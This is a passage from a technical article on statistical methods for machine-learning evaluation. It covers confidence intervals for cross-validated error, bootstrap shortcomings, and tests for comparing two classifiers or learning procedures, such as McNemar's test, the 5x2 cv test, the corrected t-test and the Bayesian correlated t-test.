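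The study tested all 13 methods on linear or logistic regression, ridge regression, decision trees and random forests, but tested only the best methods on boosted trees, neural networks and a tuned lasso. It used eight losses, but the main comparison used only squared error for regression and the error rate for classification. The main comparison also left out three regression sources on which every method did badly, so the averages make all the methods look somewhat better than they are.

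A method passed the first round if its average coverage was no more than 10 points below 95% and its relative width was at most 8. Six methods failed: the single and repeated versions of replace-one cross-validation, the out-of-bag and .632+ intervals, and the location-shifted and two-stage bootstraps. The table shows the other seven.

| Interval | Model fits | Coverage of nominal 95% intervals | Width |
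|---|---|---|---|
| Holdout, 90/10 | 1 | About 91% | Much wider than the next two |
| Pooled losses, 5 or 10 folds | 5 or 10 | Good but slightly low, worse for decision trees | Small |
| Corrected spread, 25 splits of 90/10 | 25 | Close to 95% | Small |
| Conservative method | 105 to 510 | Slightly above 95% | Somewhat wider |
| Nested cross-validation, 5 folds | 75 to 5,000 | Slightly above 95% on small data, too low for neural networks with 75 fits | Slightly wide on small data |
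| Two-fold, repeated 5 times | 10 | Near 95% only from 5,000 examples, falling with size for random forests | Within the limit |
| Bootstrap case cross-validation | About 6,400 for 100 examples | Acceptable | Within the limit |

The researchers then dropped bootstrap case cross-validation because it took too much computation, and repeated two-fold cross-validation because its coverage was poor. They also dropped the leave-one-out version of the pooled losses, which did noticeably worse on small datasets.

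Holdout intervals have fairly good coverage because the test losses are independent, which makes their standard error easy to estimate. The holdout score is still imprecise. For ridge regression on 1,000 examples of the particle data, its root-mean-square error was 0.049, compared with 0.017 to 0.026 for the four other scores tested.

For a random forest on 10,000 examples, holdout took 2.5 seconds, ten-fold cross-validation 25 seconds, the corrected spread 60 seconds, the conservative method (105 fits) 105 seconds, and nested cross-validation (75 fits) 120 seconds. The conservative method was faster than nested cross-validation, despite needing more fits, because most of its models train on less than half the data.

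### The recommendations

For datasets of up to 100 examples, Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues recommend either nested cross-validation with five folds and at least 25 reshuffles (at least 625 fits) or the conservative method with 25 halvings and at least ten splits (at least 510 fits). For larger datasets, they recommend the corrected spread over at least 25 splits of 90/10 or, as an alternative, the conservative method with ten halvings and five splits (105 fits). The alternative gives very slightly better coverage but wider intervals.

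They tested no sizes between 100 and 500, so where to switch is a matter of judgement. Many datasets are near this range. Eve and colleagues report that, among the most-used fifth of datasets on OpenML, a public repository, more than half have fewer than 1,000 examples.

The interval based on the corrected spread worked well only when 90% of the data was used for training. It became narrower and its width varied less as splits were added, up to about 50. With 10,000 examples, however, its coverage for decision trees fell as the number of splits rose.

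Every method's intervals contained the trained model's risk about as often as they contained the expected risk. Whether a score estimated one more precisely than the other depended more on the learner and the data than on the resampling method. For ordinary tabular problems, a laboratory can therefore choose an interval without first deciding which risk it wants to estimate.

### Why the bootstrap intervals did badly

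The benchmark's final recommendations include none of the five bootstrap methods, but some of these methods used few resamples. The out-of-bag interval used at most 1,000 bootstrap samples on datasets of 100 or 500 examples and at most 100 on larger datasets, without Efron and Tibshirani's correction for the limited number of samples.

For a classifier that always makes the same mistakes, the interval would be about 14 times too wide with 100 bootstrap samples and 10,000 examples, by the earlier calculation, but only 9% too wide with 1,000 bootstrap samples and 100 examples. The .632+ interval has the same problem.

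The two-stage bootstrap used at most 200 outer samples, although its designers recommend 1,000 or 2,000. More resamples would not have fixed the location-shifted bootstrap's intervals, which are too narrow for learners that memorise their training data.

The benchmark did not include the bootstrap that Cai and colleagues designed for repeated splits. In their lasso regression with 90 examples and 1,000 inputs, this bootstrap's size-adjusted 95% intervals contained the fitted model's risk 98.8% of the time, compared with 93.9% for nested cross-validation. Bootstrap intervals can therefore reach adequate coverage, but this method took thousands of fits, or 500 in its shortened form. Cross-validation's main advantage is that it gets similar coverage with less computation.

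### Why intervals miss

Training on less data than the final model will have shifts the whole interval. The damage can grow with the dataset, because the interval may narrow faster than the bias shrinks. Suppose a learner's expected risk after m examples is

0.10 + 0.5/m^(1/4).

Two-fold cross-validation trains on half the data, so it gives a biased estimate of the risk of a model trained on all of it. With 1,000 examples the bias is 0.017, or 1.3 standard errors, and a 95% interval from the pooled losses contains the full-data risk about 74% of the time. With 10,000 examples the bias falls to 0.009, but the standard error falls faster, so the bias is 2.6 standard errors and coverage is about 27%. In the benchmark, coverage for random forests also fell as the dataset grew, both with repeated two-fold cross-validation and with a holdout that trained on two thirds of the data. The holdout interval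 still contained the risk of the model trained on those two thirds at a steady rate.

When a model has many inputs, this bias may never disappear. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) proves this for logistic regression when the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of examples. With one input for every ten examples, ten-fold cross-validation converges to the performance of a model with one input for every nine examples. The out-of-bag and .632 estimates converge to other values.

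Intervals built from pooled losses also leave out the variance from refitting. In the benchmark, they contained the average risk of the fold models at a steady rate, but for decision trees they contained the risk of the full-data model less often, and using more folds lowered that rate further. Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues suggest that their untuned trees were too sensitive to single examples to satisfy the method's stability condition.

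Heavy-tailed losses cause a different failure. Suppose one example in 500 has a squared error of 1,000 and the rest have errors close to 1, so the true average is about 3. A sample of 100 has an 82% chance of containing none of the extreme examples. The estimated error would then be near 1 with a narrow interval, and resampling those 100 examples could not reveal the problem.

Two of the three omitted sources had heavy-tailed outcomes. Capping the largest squared errors considerably improved coverage on one of them, where the inputs had no relation to the outcome. Coverage was worst for log-loss, the only one of the three classification losses without an upper limit. Capping changes what the loss measures, so it is a solution only if the laboratory does not care how large the worst errors are.

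The main problem with the third omitted source, which describes protein structures, was that its strongly correlated inputs made linear and ridge regression fits unstable. Coverage was poor for both methods, and for ridge regression it got worse as the dataset grew. The tree-based methods did not have these problems on the same data.

A good method can also perform poorly with too few repetitions. With only three reshuffles, nested cross-validation did notably worse on neural networks. Almost all of its standard errors in that case equaled the upper or lower limit that Bates and colleagues set, so the estimate itself had little effect.

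### Real datasets and AUC

Schulz-Kümpel and colleagues studied only independent examples, almost all of them synthetic, and left out AUC. In *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, Roth (2026) measured the coverage of AUC intervals on about 1,800 real datasets with two classes. Roth ran five-fold cross-validation on half of each dataset and used the other half to estimate the true AUC. The half-width of the usual interval is 1.96 times the standard deviation of the fold scores, divided by √5. This interval contained the held-out value only 55% of the time. Replacing 1.96 with the larger value from Student's t distribution raised this to 70%.

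Part of the shortfall comes from the study design. The held-out half is no larger than the half used for cross-validation, so the AUC treated as true is about as noisy as the cross-validation score. Even a perfectly calibrated 95% interval would therefore contain that AUC only about 83% of the time. If the five fold scores were independent and normal, the usual interval would contain it about 76% of the time and the t version about 88%. The observed figures are lower still, so the intervals probably are too narrow, but by less than a comparison of 55% with 95% would suggest.

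Roth then compared several intervals using three repetitions of five-fold cross-validation.

| Interval | Logistic regression | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Fold spread divided by √k, normal multiplier | 61.4% | 57.2% |
| The same, t multiplier | 74.6% | 71.5% |
| Nadeau and Bengio's correction | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Cross-validation rerun on 500 bootstrap samples | 66.9% | 22.4% |
| Fold spread without division | 87.4% | 86.5% |

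Roth recommends the last interval and calls it Conservative-Z, although Nadeau and Bengio used that name for a different method. Measuring coverage against a noisy estimate of the true AUC favours wide intervals, and this one is more than twice as wide as the usual interval. Against the exact AUC, it would have about 99% coverage if the five fold scores were independent. The comparison is therefore weak evidence for preferring Conservative-Z to the corrected spread, which Roth applied to folds although it was designed for independent random splits.

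Roth attributes the bootstrap's 22.4% to the instability of decision trees, but duplicate examples could also explain it. If the program assigned copies to folds at random, about 55% of the test examples in a bootstrap sample would have a copy in the training data. Roth's separate experiments copied 10% of the test rows into the training data, and decision trees showed the largest effect among six learners. With copies in both sets, the trees' bootstrapped scores would be too high, and the interval would miss the true error even if the laboratory estimated its width carefully.

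### Medical images

André, Heitz and colleagues (2026) studied intervals for finished models in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*. They took the results of 19 models on each of 12 classification tasks and another 19 on each of 12 segmentation tasks, in which a model outlines a structure such as a tumour. They fitted a smooth distribution to each model's results, treated it as the truth, and drew 10,000 test sets of each size from it.

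The percentile bootstrap, which takes the middle 95% of the resampled scores, was the most reliable choice across settings. The "basic" bootstrap, which reflects that range around the observed score, was usually the worst. The BCa bootstrap, the default in the Python library SciPy, adjusts the percentiles for bias and skewness. It worked well for averages but failed for medians, where its coverage fell as the test set grew.

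With ten test images, the Wilson interval, which uses a formula for proportions, contained the true accuracy close to 95% of the time, against 91% for the percentile bootstrap. But the intervals were about 0.5 wide, so good coverage was of little practical use. Getting intervals 0.1 wide took about 250 images for classification and about 50 for segmentation, where each image gets a detailed score instead of being marked right or wrong.

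Coverage also depended on the metric. It reached about 94% with 50 test images for accuracy, but required 150 for balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class and so depends heavily on rare classes. At a test size of 50, 18 of the 23 severe coverage failures for balanced accuracy occurred on imbalanced datasets. André and colleagues assumed independent images, so their sample sizes are too small for test sets with several images per patient.

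### When the target matters

For some measures, it matters whether the interval is for the final model or the learning procedure. *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models* (Takano, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) shows that the two-stage and location-shifted bootstraps reproduce the variation relevant to the procedure's average performance, not the final model's.

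The difference is greatest for the calibration slope, which measures whether predicted risks are too extreme or too cautious. Its ideal value is 1. Ordinary logistic regression always has a slope of exactly 1 on its own training data. The width of the location-shifted interval depends on how much this training slope varies, so the interval shrinks to a point. Two-stage bootstrap intervals also contained the true value far too rarely, even with larger samples.

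Takano and colleagues propose a replacement that needs only one level of resampling. For each bootstrap sample, the analyst fits a model and computes

original model's training score − bootstrap model's score on its own sample + bootstrap model's score on the original data.

The interval is the middle 95% of these values. A nested version, which recalculates the optimism within each bootstrap sample, generally came closer to the intended coverage than the two older methods for AUC, Brier score and log-loss. The simpler version gave similar results unless there were few events per input, when its intervals could be too narrow.

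### Choosing an interval

The table applies when the examples are independent and the loss has no extreme values. The entries for 25 or more fits on datasets of up to 10,000 examples mostly follow the benchmark's recommendations, and the others are inferences from its results. The corrected spread and the conservative method also work for AUC, but pooled losses and nested cross-validation do not.

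| Examples | 1 fit | 5 to 10 fits | 25 to 105 fits | 500 fits or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 100 | Holdout, usually too wide to be useful | Pooled losses, probably too narrow | Corrected spread, 25 splits of 90/10 | Nested cross-validation with 25 reshuffles, or the conservative method with 25 halvings |
| About 500 | Holdout, 90/10, with a wide interval | Pooled losses if the learner is stable | Corrected spread, or the conservative method with 10 halvings | As for 100 examples |
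| 1,000 to 10,000 | Holdout, 90/10 | Pooled losses from 10 folds if the learner is stable | Corrected spread, or the conservative method with 10 halvings | Corrected spread with about 50 splits is usually enough |
| More than 10,000 | Holdout with a large test part | Pooled losses from 5 or 10 folds | Corrected spread if training noise matters | Rarely worth the cost |

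## Comparing two systems on the same data

A laboratory that is choosing between two classifiers, A and B, needs a standard error for the difference between their scores. The variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

If the laboratory tests A and B on different photographs, the covariance is zero and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two variances. If it tests both on the same photographs, which statisticians call pairing, the difference usually varies less, because a photograph that is hard for one classifier tends to be hard for the other, which makes the covariance positive.

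Suppose the laboratory tests both on the same 1,000 photographs. A scores 80% and B scores 82%.

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 760 | 40 |
| A wrong | 60 | 140 |

For a single photograph, the results have variances of 0.1600 for A and 0.1476 for B, and a covariance of 0.760 − 0.80 × 0.82 = 0.104. The standard error of the difference is therefore

unpaired: √( (0.1600 + 0.1476) / 1,000 ) = 0.0175,

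paired: √( (0.1600 + 0.1476 − 2 × 0.104) / 1,000 ) = 0.0100.

The 95% interval for B's advantage runs from −1.4 to 5.4 percentage points without pairing, and from just above 0 to 4.0 points with it. With separate test sets, the laboratory would need about 3,100 photographs per classifier to match the paired interval's precision. Checking whether the two classifiers' own intervals overlap also ignores the pairing. Those intervals, 77.5% to 82.5% and 79.6% to 84.4%, overlap heavily.

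As with two equally good models, the paired standard error depends almost entirely on d, the share of the m test items on which exactly one classifier is right. If their scores differ by δ, it is

√( (d − δ²) / m ).

Here d is 0.10. If the two classifiers made their mistakes independently, d would be about 0.31 and pairing would gain nothing.

### McNemar's test and the paired test-set bootstrap

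McNemar's test uses only the 100 photographs on which the classifiers disagree. If both have the same risk, each disagreement is equally likely to favour either one, like the toss of a fair coin. Write n₀₁ and n₁₀ for the two counts, here 60 and 40. The statistic is

χ² = (n₀₁ − n₁₀)² / (n₀₁ + n₁₀) = 20²/100 = 4.00.

Under the null hypothesis of equal risk, the statistic exceeds 3.84 about 5% of the time. Stata's *Approximate statistical tests for comparing binary classifier error rates using H2OML* (2025) gives this form, which yields a p-value of 0.046. Dietterich subtracts 1 from the gap between the counts before squaring, because counts are whole numbers and the chi-squared distribution is continuous. That gives 19²/100 = 3.61 and a p-value of 0.057, the same as an exact binomial test.

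So whether the difference is significant at the 5% level depends on a detail of the formula. The evidence is weak either way. If B's true advantage were exactly two points, a second test on 1,000 new photographs would give a χ² above 3.84 only about half the time.

The same two-point gap can be much stronger or weaker evidence. If B alone were right on 20 photographs and A alone on none, the exact p-value would be about 0.000002. With counts of 160 and 140, it would be roughly 0.25.

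The paired test-set bootstrap gives an interval for the same comparison. The laboratory resamples the test photographs, keeping both classifiers' results for each photograph together, and records the difference between the two scores in each resample. For accuracy, the standard deviation of these differences is 0.0100. Resampling A's and B's results separately breaks the pairing and gives 0.0175. The bootstrap is most useful for differences in F1 or AUC, which the formula for d does not cover.

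### Two trained models or two learning procedures

McNemar's test and the paired test-set bootstrap both compare two trained models. Neither includes the effect of drawing other training data or other seeds. Suppose that retraining A and B on fresh samples would change the true difference between them with a standard deviation of 0.012. For someone comparing the learning procedures, the standard error is then

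√( 0.010² + 0.012² ) = 0.0156,

and a difference of 0.020 is only 1.3 standard errors from zero.

Dietterich classified nine statistical questions in machine learning, mainly to distinguish such comparisons from one another. Eight of the questions concern a single source of data. The table gives the approach he described for each.

| Question | Plenty of data | Little data |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is this trained classifier? | Binomial interval on a separate test set | Estimate the learning procedure's accuracy at about this training size |
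| Which of two trained classifiers is better? | McNemar's test on a separate test set | Find out which procedure is usually better, and choose its classifier |
| How accurate is a learning procedure? | Train on several disjoint samples, test on one common set | Stratified ten-fold cross-validation |
| Which of two procedures is better? | The same design, followed by an analysis of variance | The five tests that he compared |

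Dietterich's ninth question is which procedure will do better on new kinds of data, given results from several sources. He considered it perhaps the most fundamental question and left it for future research.

### Splits that reuse data

When data are scarce, the laboratory compares procedures A and B by training and testing both on many splits of the same 1,000 photographs. Let Dⱼ be B's accuracy minus A's in split j. Using the same split for both procedures makes each Dⱼ less noisy, but every Dⱼ still comes from the same photographs. If these happen to include many that suit B, B will have an advantage in every split. Neither pairing nor adding splits removes this correlation between the differences.

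Suppose the laboratory runs ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation. The 100 differences have a mean of 0.010 and a standard deviation of 0.030. An ordinary t-test treats them as independent:

t = 0.010 / (0.030/√100) = 3.33.

The corrected t-test uses the factor that Nadeau and Bengio derived for the spread over repeated splits. Each fold has 100 test and 900 training photographs, so

t = 0.010 / ( 0.030 × √(1/100 + 100/900) ) = 0.010/0.0104 = 0.96.

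The p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.34, and the 95% interval runs from −0.011 to 0.031. If the correlation between differences is 0.1, as the correction assumes, the ordinary test would give a significant result for two equally good procedures about 57% of the time.

The correction can be too large for a single run of cross-validation, whose test folds do not overlap. In *A Bayesian approach for comparing cross-validated algorithms on multiple data sets*, Corani and Benavoli (2015) raise the opposite concern about repeated runs, arguing that overlapping test sets add a correlation that researchers usually ignore.

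A short calculation suggests that the correction suits repeated runs well. The 100 differences form 4,950 pairs. In 91% of these pairs, the two differences come from different runs, and their test folds share a tenth of their photographs on average. If the mistakes do not depend on the training examples, that overlap produces a correlation of 0.1, which is the value the correction assumes. The corrected standard error would then be only about 5% too large, compared with 45% for a single ten-fold run. It can still be too small if the choice of training examples affects the difference between the two systems.

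Weka's *Class PairedCorrectedTTester* applies the corrected test to experiments run in Weka, a machine-learning program. CRAN's *Corrected test statistics for comparing machine learning models on correlated samples* describes correctR, an R package with versions of the test for random splits, k-fold cross-validation and repeated k-fold cross-validation.

### Dietterich's comparison of five tests

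Before Nadeau and Bengio proposed their correction, Dietterich measured how often five tests gave false positives when comparing equally accurate procedures. Each test had a nominal false-positive rate of 5%.

| Test | Model fits for both systems | False positives | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test on one split | 2 | Never above 5% | Use when each system can be trained only once |
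| Unpaired difference of two proportions on one split | 2 | Above 5% in some simulations, acceptable on realistic data | Never use |
| Ordinary t-test on 30 random splits | 60 | Far above 5% | Never use |
| Ordinary t-test on ten-fold cross-validation | 20 | Up to about 10% on realistic data | Use only if missing a real difference is the worse mistake |
| 5×2 cross-validated t-test | 20 | Acceptable | Use when each system can be trained ten times |

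The first experiments simulated two classifiers, A and B, without training them. Each classifier got each example wrong with a fixed probability. In one half of the population, A's error rate was half the average and B's was one and a half times the average, and in the other half the rates were reversed. The two were equally accurate overall, but a sample with too many examples from one half favoured the classifier that did better on that half.

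In this design, pairing makes the standard error larger. At an average error rate of 40%, A is wrong on 20% of one half of the examples and 60% of the other, and B the reverse. They disagree on 56% of examples, compared with 48% if their mistakes were independent. The covariance between their errors is therefore negative, so the unpaired formula gives a standard error that is too small, and the unpaired test has a false-positive rate of about 7%. Dietterich suspected that real learners rarely behave like this, since most of their mistakes lie near the boundary between classes.

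The t-test on random splits produced more false positives as the number of splits grew. With 300 examples, a third of them in each test set, and an average error rate of 10%, the correlation between splits is only about 0.02, but the variance formula still implies a false-positive rate of about 11% with 30 splits and 24% with 100. A researcher who keeps adding splits will eventually find a statistically significant difference between almost any two procedures.

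Dietterich then ran C4.5 and a nearest-neighbour classifier on three problems: an artificial one, letter recognition and diabetes diagnosis. He handicapped the better learner on each problem until both had equal average accuracy. On the first two problems, he distorted the distances that the nearest-neighbour classifier used. On the diabetes data, he added random errors to C4.5's answers. The tests train on 270, 200 or 150 of the 300 examples, and learners with equal accuracy at one size may differ at another, so he had to match them separately at each size.

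In these experiments, the t-test on ten folds had up to twice the intended rate of false positives. The differences between the two systems' scores on each fold had a small positive correlation, while differences from independent datasets had none. With ten folds, a correlation of just 0.04 raises the false-positive rate from 5% to about 9%.

McNemar's good record may not hold on larger test sets. Dietterich's test sets had only 100 examples, so test-sampling noise was large compared with any difference caused by the training data. Suppose two equally good procedures disagree on 25% of examples, and the true difference between their trained models varies with a standard deviation of 0.02. With 100 test examples, the false-positive rate is about 7% before the continuity correction lowers it. With 10,000, it is about 63%, because the test is precise enough to detect real differences between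 the two trained models, and these are a poor guide to which procedure is better.

None of the tests reliably detected real differences with so little data. On letter recognition, even a gap of ten percentage points produced a significant result only about a third of the time. If two classifiers disagree on 45 of 100 test examples, the standard error of their difference is about 6.7 points, so a low detection rate is expected. The t-test on ten folds was the most powerful, partly because it rejected true null hypotheses too often. Dietterich called his conclusions tentative because they came from two learners and three datasets.

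### The 5×2 cross-validated test

Dietterich designed the 5×2 test after tracing the large t values from ten-fold cross-validation to their numerator. The spread of the fold differences was only slightly too small, but the average difference was sometimes far from the truth. He therefore replaced the average with the difference from a single fold. The test works as follows:

1. Shuffle the 1,000 photographs and divide them into halves of 500.
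2. Train A and B on the first half and test both on the second. Record the difference between their error rates, p₁.
3. Swap the halves and record the second difference, p₂.
4. Compute s² = (p₁ − p̄)² + (p₂ − p̄)², where p̄ is the average of p₁ and p₂.
5. Repeat this with four more shuffles.
6. Divide p₁ from the first shuffle by the square root of the average of the five values of s². Compare the result with a t distribution with five degrees of freedom, whose 5% threshold is 2.57.

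He chose two folds because they give large test sets and training sets with no examples in common. He settled on five shuffles by experiment, since both fewer and more raised the false-positive rate. Fewer shuffles make the variance estimate noisy, while the increase with more shuffles is probably due to the dependence between them.

The derivation assumes that the two differences within a shuffle are independent, that the five variances are independent, and that the numerator is independent of the denominator. Dietterich acknowledged that the first two assumptions are false and that he had not proved the third. His main evidence was that simulated values of the statistic followed the t distribution fairly closely, with slightly conservative tails. The test failed in simulations where the error rates varied wildly from one shuffle to the next, so he advised checking the error rates before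 using the test.

A made-up example shows another weakness.

| Shuffle | p₁ | p₂ | s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.016 | 0.000200 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.008 | 0.000128 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.028 | 0.000128 |
| 4 | 0.032 | 0.002 | 0.000450 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.020 | 0.000002 |

The average of the last column is 0.000182, and its square root is 0.0135. The statistic is 0.036/0.0135 = 2.67, which is significant. But if the laboratory had happened to test on the other half first, the numerator would have been 0.016 and the statistic 1.19.

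Stata credits Alpaydin (1999) with pointing out that the original test arbitrarily uses one of ten possible statistics. Alpaydin's combined F test uses all ten differences:

F = (sum of the ten squared differences) / (2 × sum of the five values of s²).

In the example, the F statistic is 0.00487/0.00182 = 2.68. The 5% threshold for an F distribution with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom is 4.74, so the difference is not significant, and the order of the two halves does not affect this result. Both versions of the test use only half of the data for training, so neither is suitable when the two systems' learning curves may cross between 500 and 1,000 photographs.

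### False positives and power of the corrected tests

Nadeau and Bengio also measured power in the simulations where their corrected t-test and conservative method had acceptable false-positive rates. Both methods often rejected false hypotheses. According to Corani and Benavoli, later work by Bouckaert confirmed that the corrected test's false-positive rate is much closer to its target than the ordinary t-test's, including with standard cross-validation.

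The corrected test can be much more powerful than the 5×2 test. Suppose B is truly three points better than A on the laboratory's task, the two disagree on 10% of photographs, and their mistakes hardly depend on the training examples. With 1,000 photographs, the corrected test on ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation finds a significant difference about 80% of the time. The 5×2 test finds one only about 40% of the time, because its numerator comes from 500 test photographs and its variance estimate has only five degrees of freedom. But the 5×2 test needs only 20 model fits instead of 200, so it remains an option for systems that take long to train.

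### The same verdict on another random split

Two researchers who apply the same test to the same two systems and the same data can reach different conclusions if their random partitions of the data differ. Bouckaert and Frank (2004), in *Evaluating the replicability of significance tests for comparing learning algorithms*, proposed judging tests by their replicability as well as by their false positives and missed differences. A test has low replicability if its outcome depends strongly on the random partition. They compared the replicability of several popular tests, using standard learners and benchmark datasets.

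A laboratory can estimate replicability by rerunning the whole comparison with new shuffles and counting how many pairs of reruns agree. If k of R reruns are significant, the share of agreeing pairs is

[ k(k − 1) + (R − k)(R − k − 1) ] / [ R(R − 1) ].

With seven significant results in ten reruns this is 48/90 = 0.53, little better than a coin toss.

Averaging over more runs reduces split noise. Suppose the mean difference over all possible shuffles is 0.018 and the laboratory needs 0.020 for significance. If the average from a single ten-fold run has a standard deviation of 0.004 across shuffles, two researchers who each do one run will agree on whether the difference is significant about 57% of the time. If each averages ten runs, they will agree about 89% of the time. This is a good reason to use ten repeats, which Corani and Benavoli also recommend, citing Bouckaert.

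Bouckaert developed an estimator of replicability and found that replicability depends on both how the data are split and which test is used. He advised against sign tests, which count only how many splits each system won, because their replicability was low.

A highly replicable test can still be wrong. If researchers each run an ordinary t-test on thousands of random splits of the same dataset, nearly all of them will reach the same conclusion, usually that the difference is "significant", even if the two procedures are equally good. This kind of replicability also applies only to new shuffles of the same photographs, and agreement is harder to achieve on a newly collected dataset.

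### The Bayesian correlated t-test

A p-value of 0.17 is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large in B's favour if the two procedures were equally good. Many people misread it as a 17% chance that B is no better than A. Corani and Benavoli developed a Bayesian version of the corrected test that gives the probability that one procedure is better.

Corani and Benavoli model the J differences between the two systems' scores as draws from a normal distribution with mean μ, the true average difference, in which every pair of differences has the same correlation ρ. They prove that ρ cannot be estimated from the data, since the likelihood is always highest at ρ = 0, whatever the scores are. This happens because a shift shared by all the differences looks the same as a change in μ. They therefore use Nadeau and Bengio's value, ρ = n_test/n.

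With a flat prior, which treats all values of μ as equally plausible in advance, the posterior distribution of μ is a Student's t distribution with

centre = mean difference,

scale = S × √( 1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ) ),

degrees of freedom = J − 1.

These are the same quantities as in the corrected t-test. In the example with ten repeats, the centre is 0.010 and the scale is 0.0104, so the probability that B is better is 0.83. This probability and the one-sided p-value, here 0.17, always add up to 1. The middle 95% of the posterior is again −0.011 to 0.031. Given the model and the prior, μ lies in this range with 95% probability, an interpretation that people often wrongly give to an ordinary confidence interval.

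The posterior also gives probabilities that a p-value cannot, such as the 47% probability that the two procedures are within one percentage point of each other. That figure is useful to a laboratory that would switch to B only for a gain of more than a point. A result of "not significant" would leave open whether the systems are similar or there are too few data.

The Bayesian result depends on the prior. If B is a small modification of A, and past modifications of this kind have changed accuracy by about zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.01, a prior that reflects this lowers the probability that B is better from 0.83 to about 0.75. Any error in the assumed correlation also affects the Bayesian result.

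Corani and Benavoli developed the test mainly to combine results from several datasets, a question Dietterich had left open. They compute the probability that B is better on each dataset, then treat B's wins on different datasets as independent events with those probabilities. If B has more than a 95% chance of winning on more than half of the datasets, they declare it significantly better. The usual alternative, the signed-rank test, uses only the average difference on each dataset and does not account for how precise that average is.

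In simulations with 50 datasets, Corani and Benavoli's method and the signed-rank test both kept false positives below 5%. Their method was generally more powerful with ten runs of cross-validation per dataset, but less powerful with one. They also compared five classifiers on 54 real datasets. Their method found the same seven differences among the ten pairs in each half of the collection and in the whole, while the signed-rank test found three in each half and six in the whole. Their method's results were therefore more consistent, though the true differences between the classifiers are unknown. Their conclusions also apply only to the datasets they used.

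### The paired bootstrap for refitted systems

The refitting bootstrap can also compare two learning procedures. The laboratory trains A and B on the same resamples, tests both on the same out-of-bag photographs, and averages the differences between their losses the same way it would average one system's losses.

Using the same resamples for both systems cancels two kinds of noise in the difference between their scores. An easy set of out-of-bag photographs raises both scores, and an unlucky training sample often lowers both. For two classifiers whose mistakes never change, with the counts from the first example, the standard deviation of the difference across resamples is 0.013 when A and B share resamples, and would be 0.023 if they used separate ones.

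As with a single system, neither figure is the standard error of the final average, which is 0.0100 here. For the same reason, the fact that B won in 94% of the resamples does not mean that B has a 94% chance of being the better procedure.

Two methods for estimating the variance of one system's score also work for the difference between two systems' scores. The first is Efron and Tibshirani's standard error for the out-of-bag estimate, which applies directly if the laboratory replaces each loss with the difference between A's loss and B's. The second is the bootstrap that Cai and colleagues designed for repeated splits, with both systems trained and tested on every split. For two systems, 400 bootstrap samples with 20 splits each require 16,000 fits.

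### A procedure for comparing two systems

To compare two trained models, the laboratory needs only one untouched test set, McNemar's test or the paired bootstrap, and the interval for the difference. To compare two learning procedures on up to about 10,000 examples, a reasonable default is the following:

1. Decide on the splits before seeing any results, for example ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, or 25 random splits of 90/10.
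2. Train and test A and B on exactly the same examples in every split. Tune each system inside the training part only, with the same amount of effort.
3. Match the random seeds where they control the same thing in both systems, such as the order of the training data, and change them from split to split. Matching helps only if it makes the two scores rise and fall together. The same seed number in two different architectures usually sets unrelated starting weights.
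4. Subtract A's score from B's in each split, and compute the mean and standard deviation S of all J differences.
5. Compute the standard error once, as S × √(1/J + n_test/n_train). Do not average the folds of each run first and apply the formula to the run averages, because their spread contains only split noise and algorithm noise.
6. Report the difference with its interval, whether or not it is significant, along with the number of splits and the training size.

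For the example with ten repeats, the result would read: "B's accuracy was 1.0 percentage point higher than A's (95% interval −1.1 to 3.1; ten repeats of ten-fold cross-validation, 900 training photographs per model, corrected t-test)."

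## When the comparison of two similar systems misleads

Pairing makes the standard error of a difference small when two systems make nearly the same mistakes. For two versions of the same system, it can become too small. Bayle (2024), in *How Good is my Learning Algorithm?*, sets out the usual paired interval from cross-validation. The laboratory subtracts A's loss from B's on every photograph and reports

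mean difference ± 1.96 × s/√N,

where s is the standard deviation of the N differences. This applies the pooled interval that Bayle and colleagues published in 2020 to differences instead of losses. In Bayle's tests with ten folds, it had the right false-positive rate and more power than five other methods. But those tests compared very different systems, such as logistic regression with a neural network. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, proved that two systems can each be stable while their difference is not, and that the interval can then fail.

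### Relative stability

For one system, the pooled interval requires the loss instability γ, which measures the effect of replacing one training example, to shrink faster than σ²/n, where σ² is the variance that comes from the test example alone. In a comparison, γ and σ² describe the difference between the two systems' losses. With n training examples per model, the relative stability is

r = nγ / σ².

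The condition is then that r approaches zero as n grows, so despite its name, a larger r means a less stable comparison.

For a single system on noisy data, σ² normally approaches a positive constant because some examples stay harder than others, so it is enough for nγ to approach zero. When two systems converge to the same predictions, σ² also approaches zero, and an instability that was harmless for one system can dominate the comparison.

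In the earlier example, replacing one training photograph changed the result on one new photograph in 100,000. With 900 training photographs, nγ is about 0.009, so r is 0.06 for a single classifier with a σ² of 0.16. If A and B disagree on 1% of photographs, and these are the same photographs whatever the training set, the σ² of their loss difference is about 0.01. If that difference is as unstable as the single classifier's loss, r is 0.9. If they disagree on 0.1%, r is 9. In practice the instability also falls as two systems become more alike, but the comparison is safe only if nγ falls faster than σ².

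### Two Lasso regressions

Bayle, Janson and Mackey compare two Lasso regressions with almost identical penalties, λ and λ + 1. Lasso regression sets small coefficients to exactly zero. They let λ grow no faster than √n, where n is the number of training examples, and in their simulations cross-validation chose penalties of about that order. With 90,000 training examples, the two penalties might be 300 and 301.

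The theorem assumes favourable data, with a linear relationship, independent normal inputs, normal noise with variance τ², and at least one input that has no effect. The proof starts with soft-thresholding, a simpler method related to the Lasso that moves each least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ/n and stops at zero. The table gives the rates for soft-thresholding.

| | One system | Difference between the two |
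|---|---|---|
| σ² | Approaches 2τ⁴ | Shrinks as 1/n² |
| γ | Shrinks as 1/n² | Shrinks no faster than 1/n^2.5 |
| r | Shrinks as 1/n | Grows at least as fast as √n |

The Lasso behaves in the same way: r approaches zero for one fit and grows at least as fast as √n for the difference.

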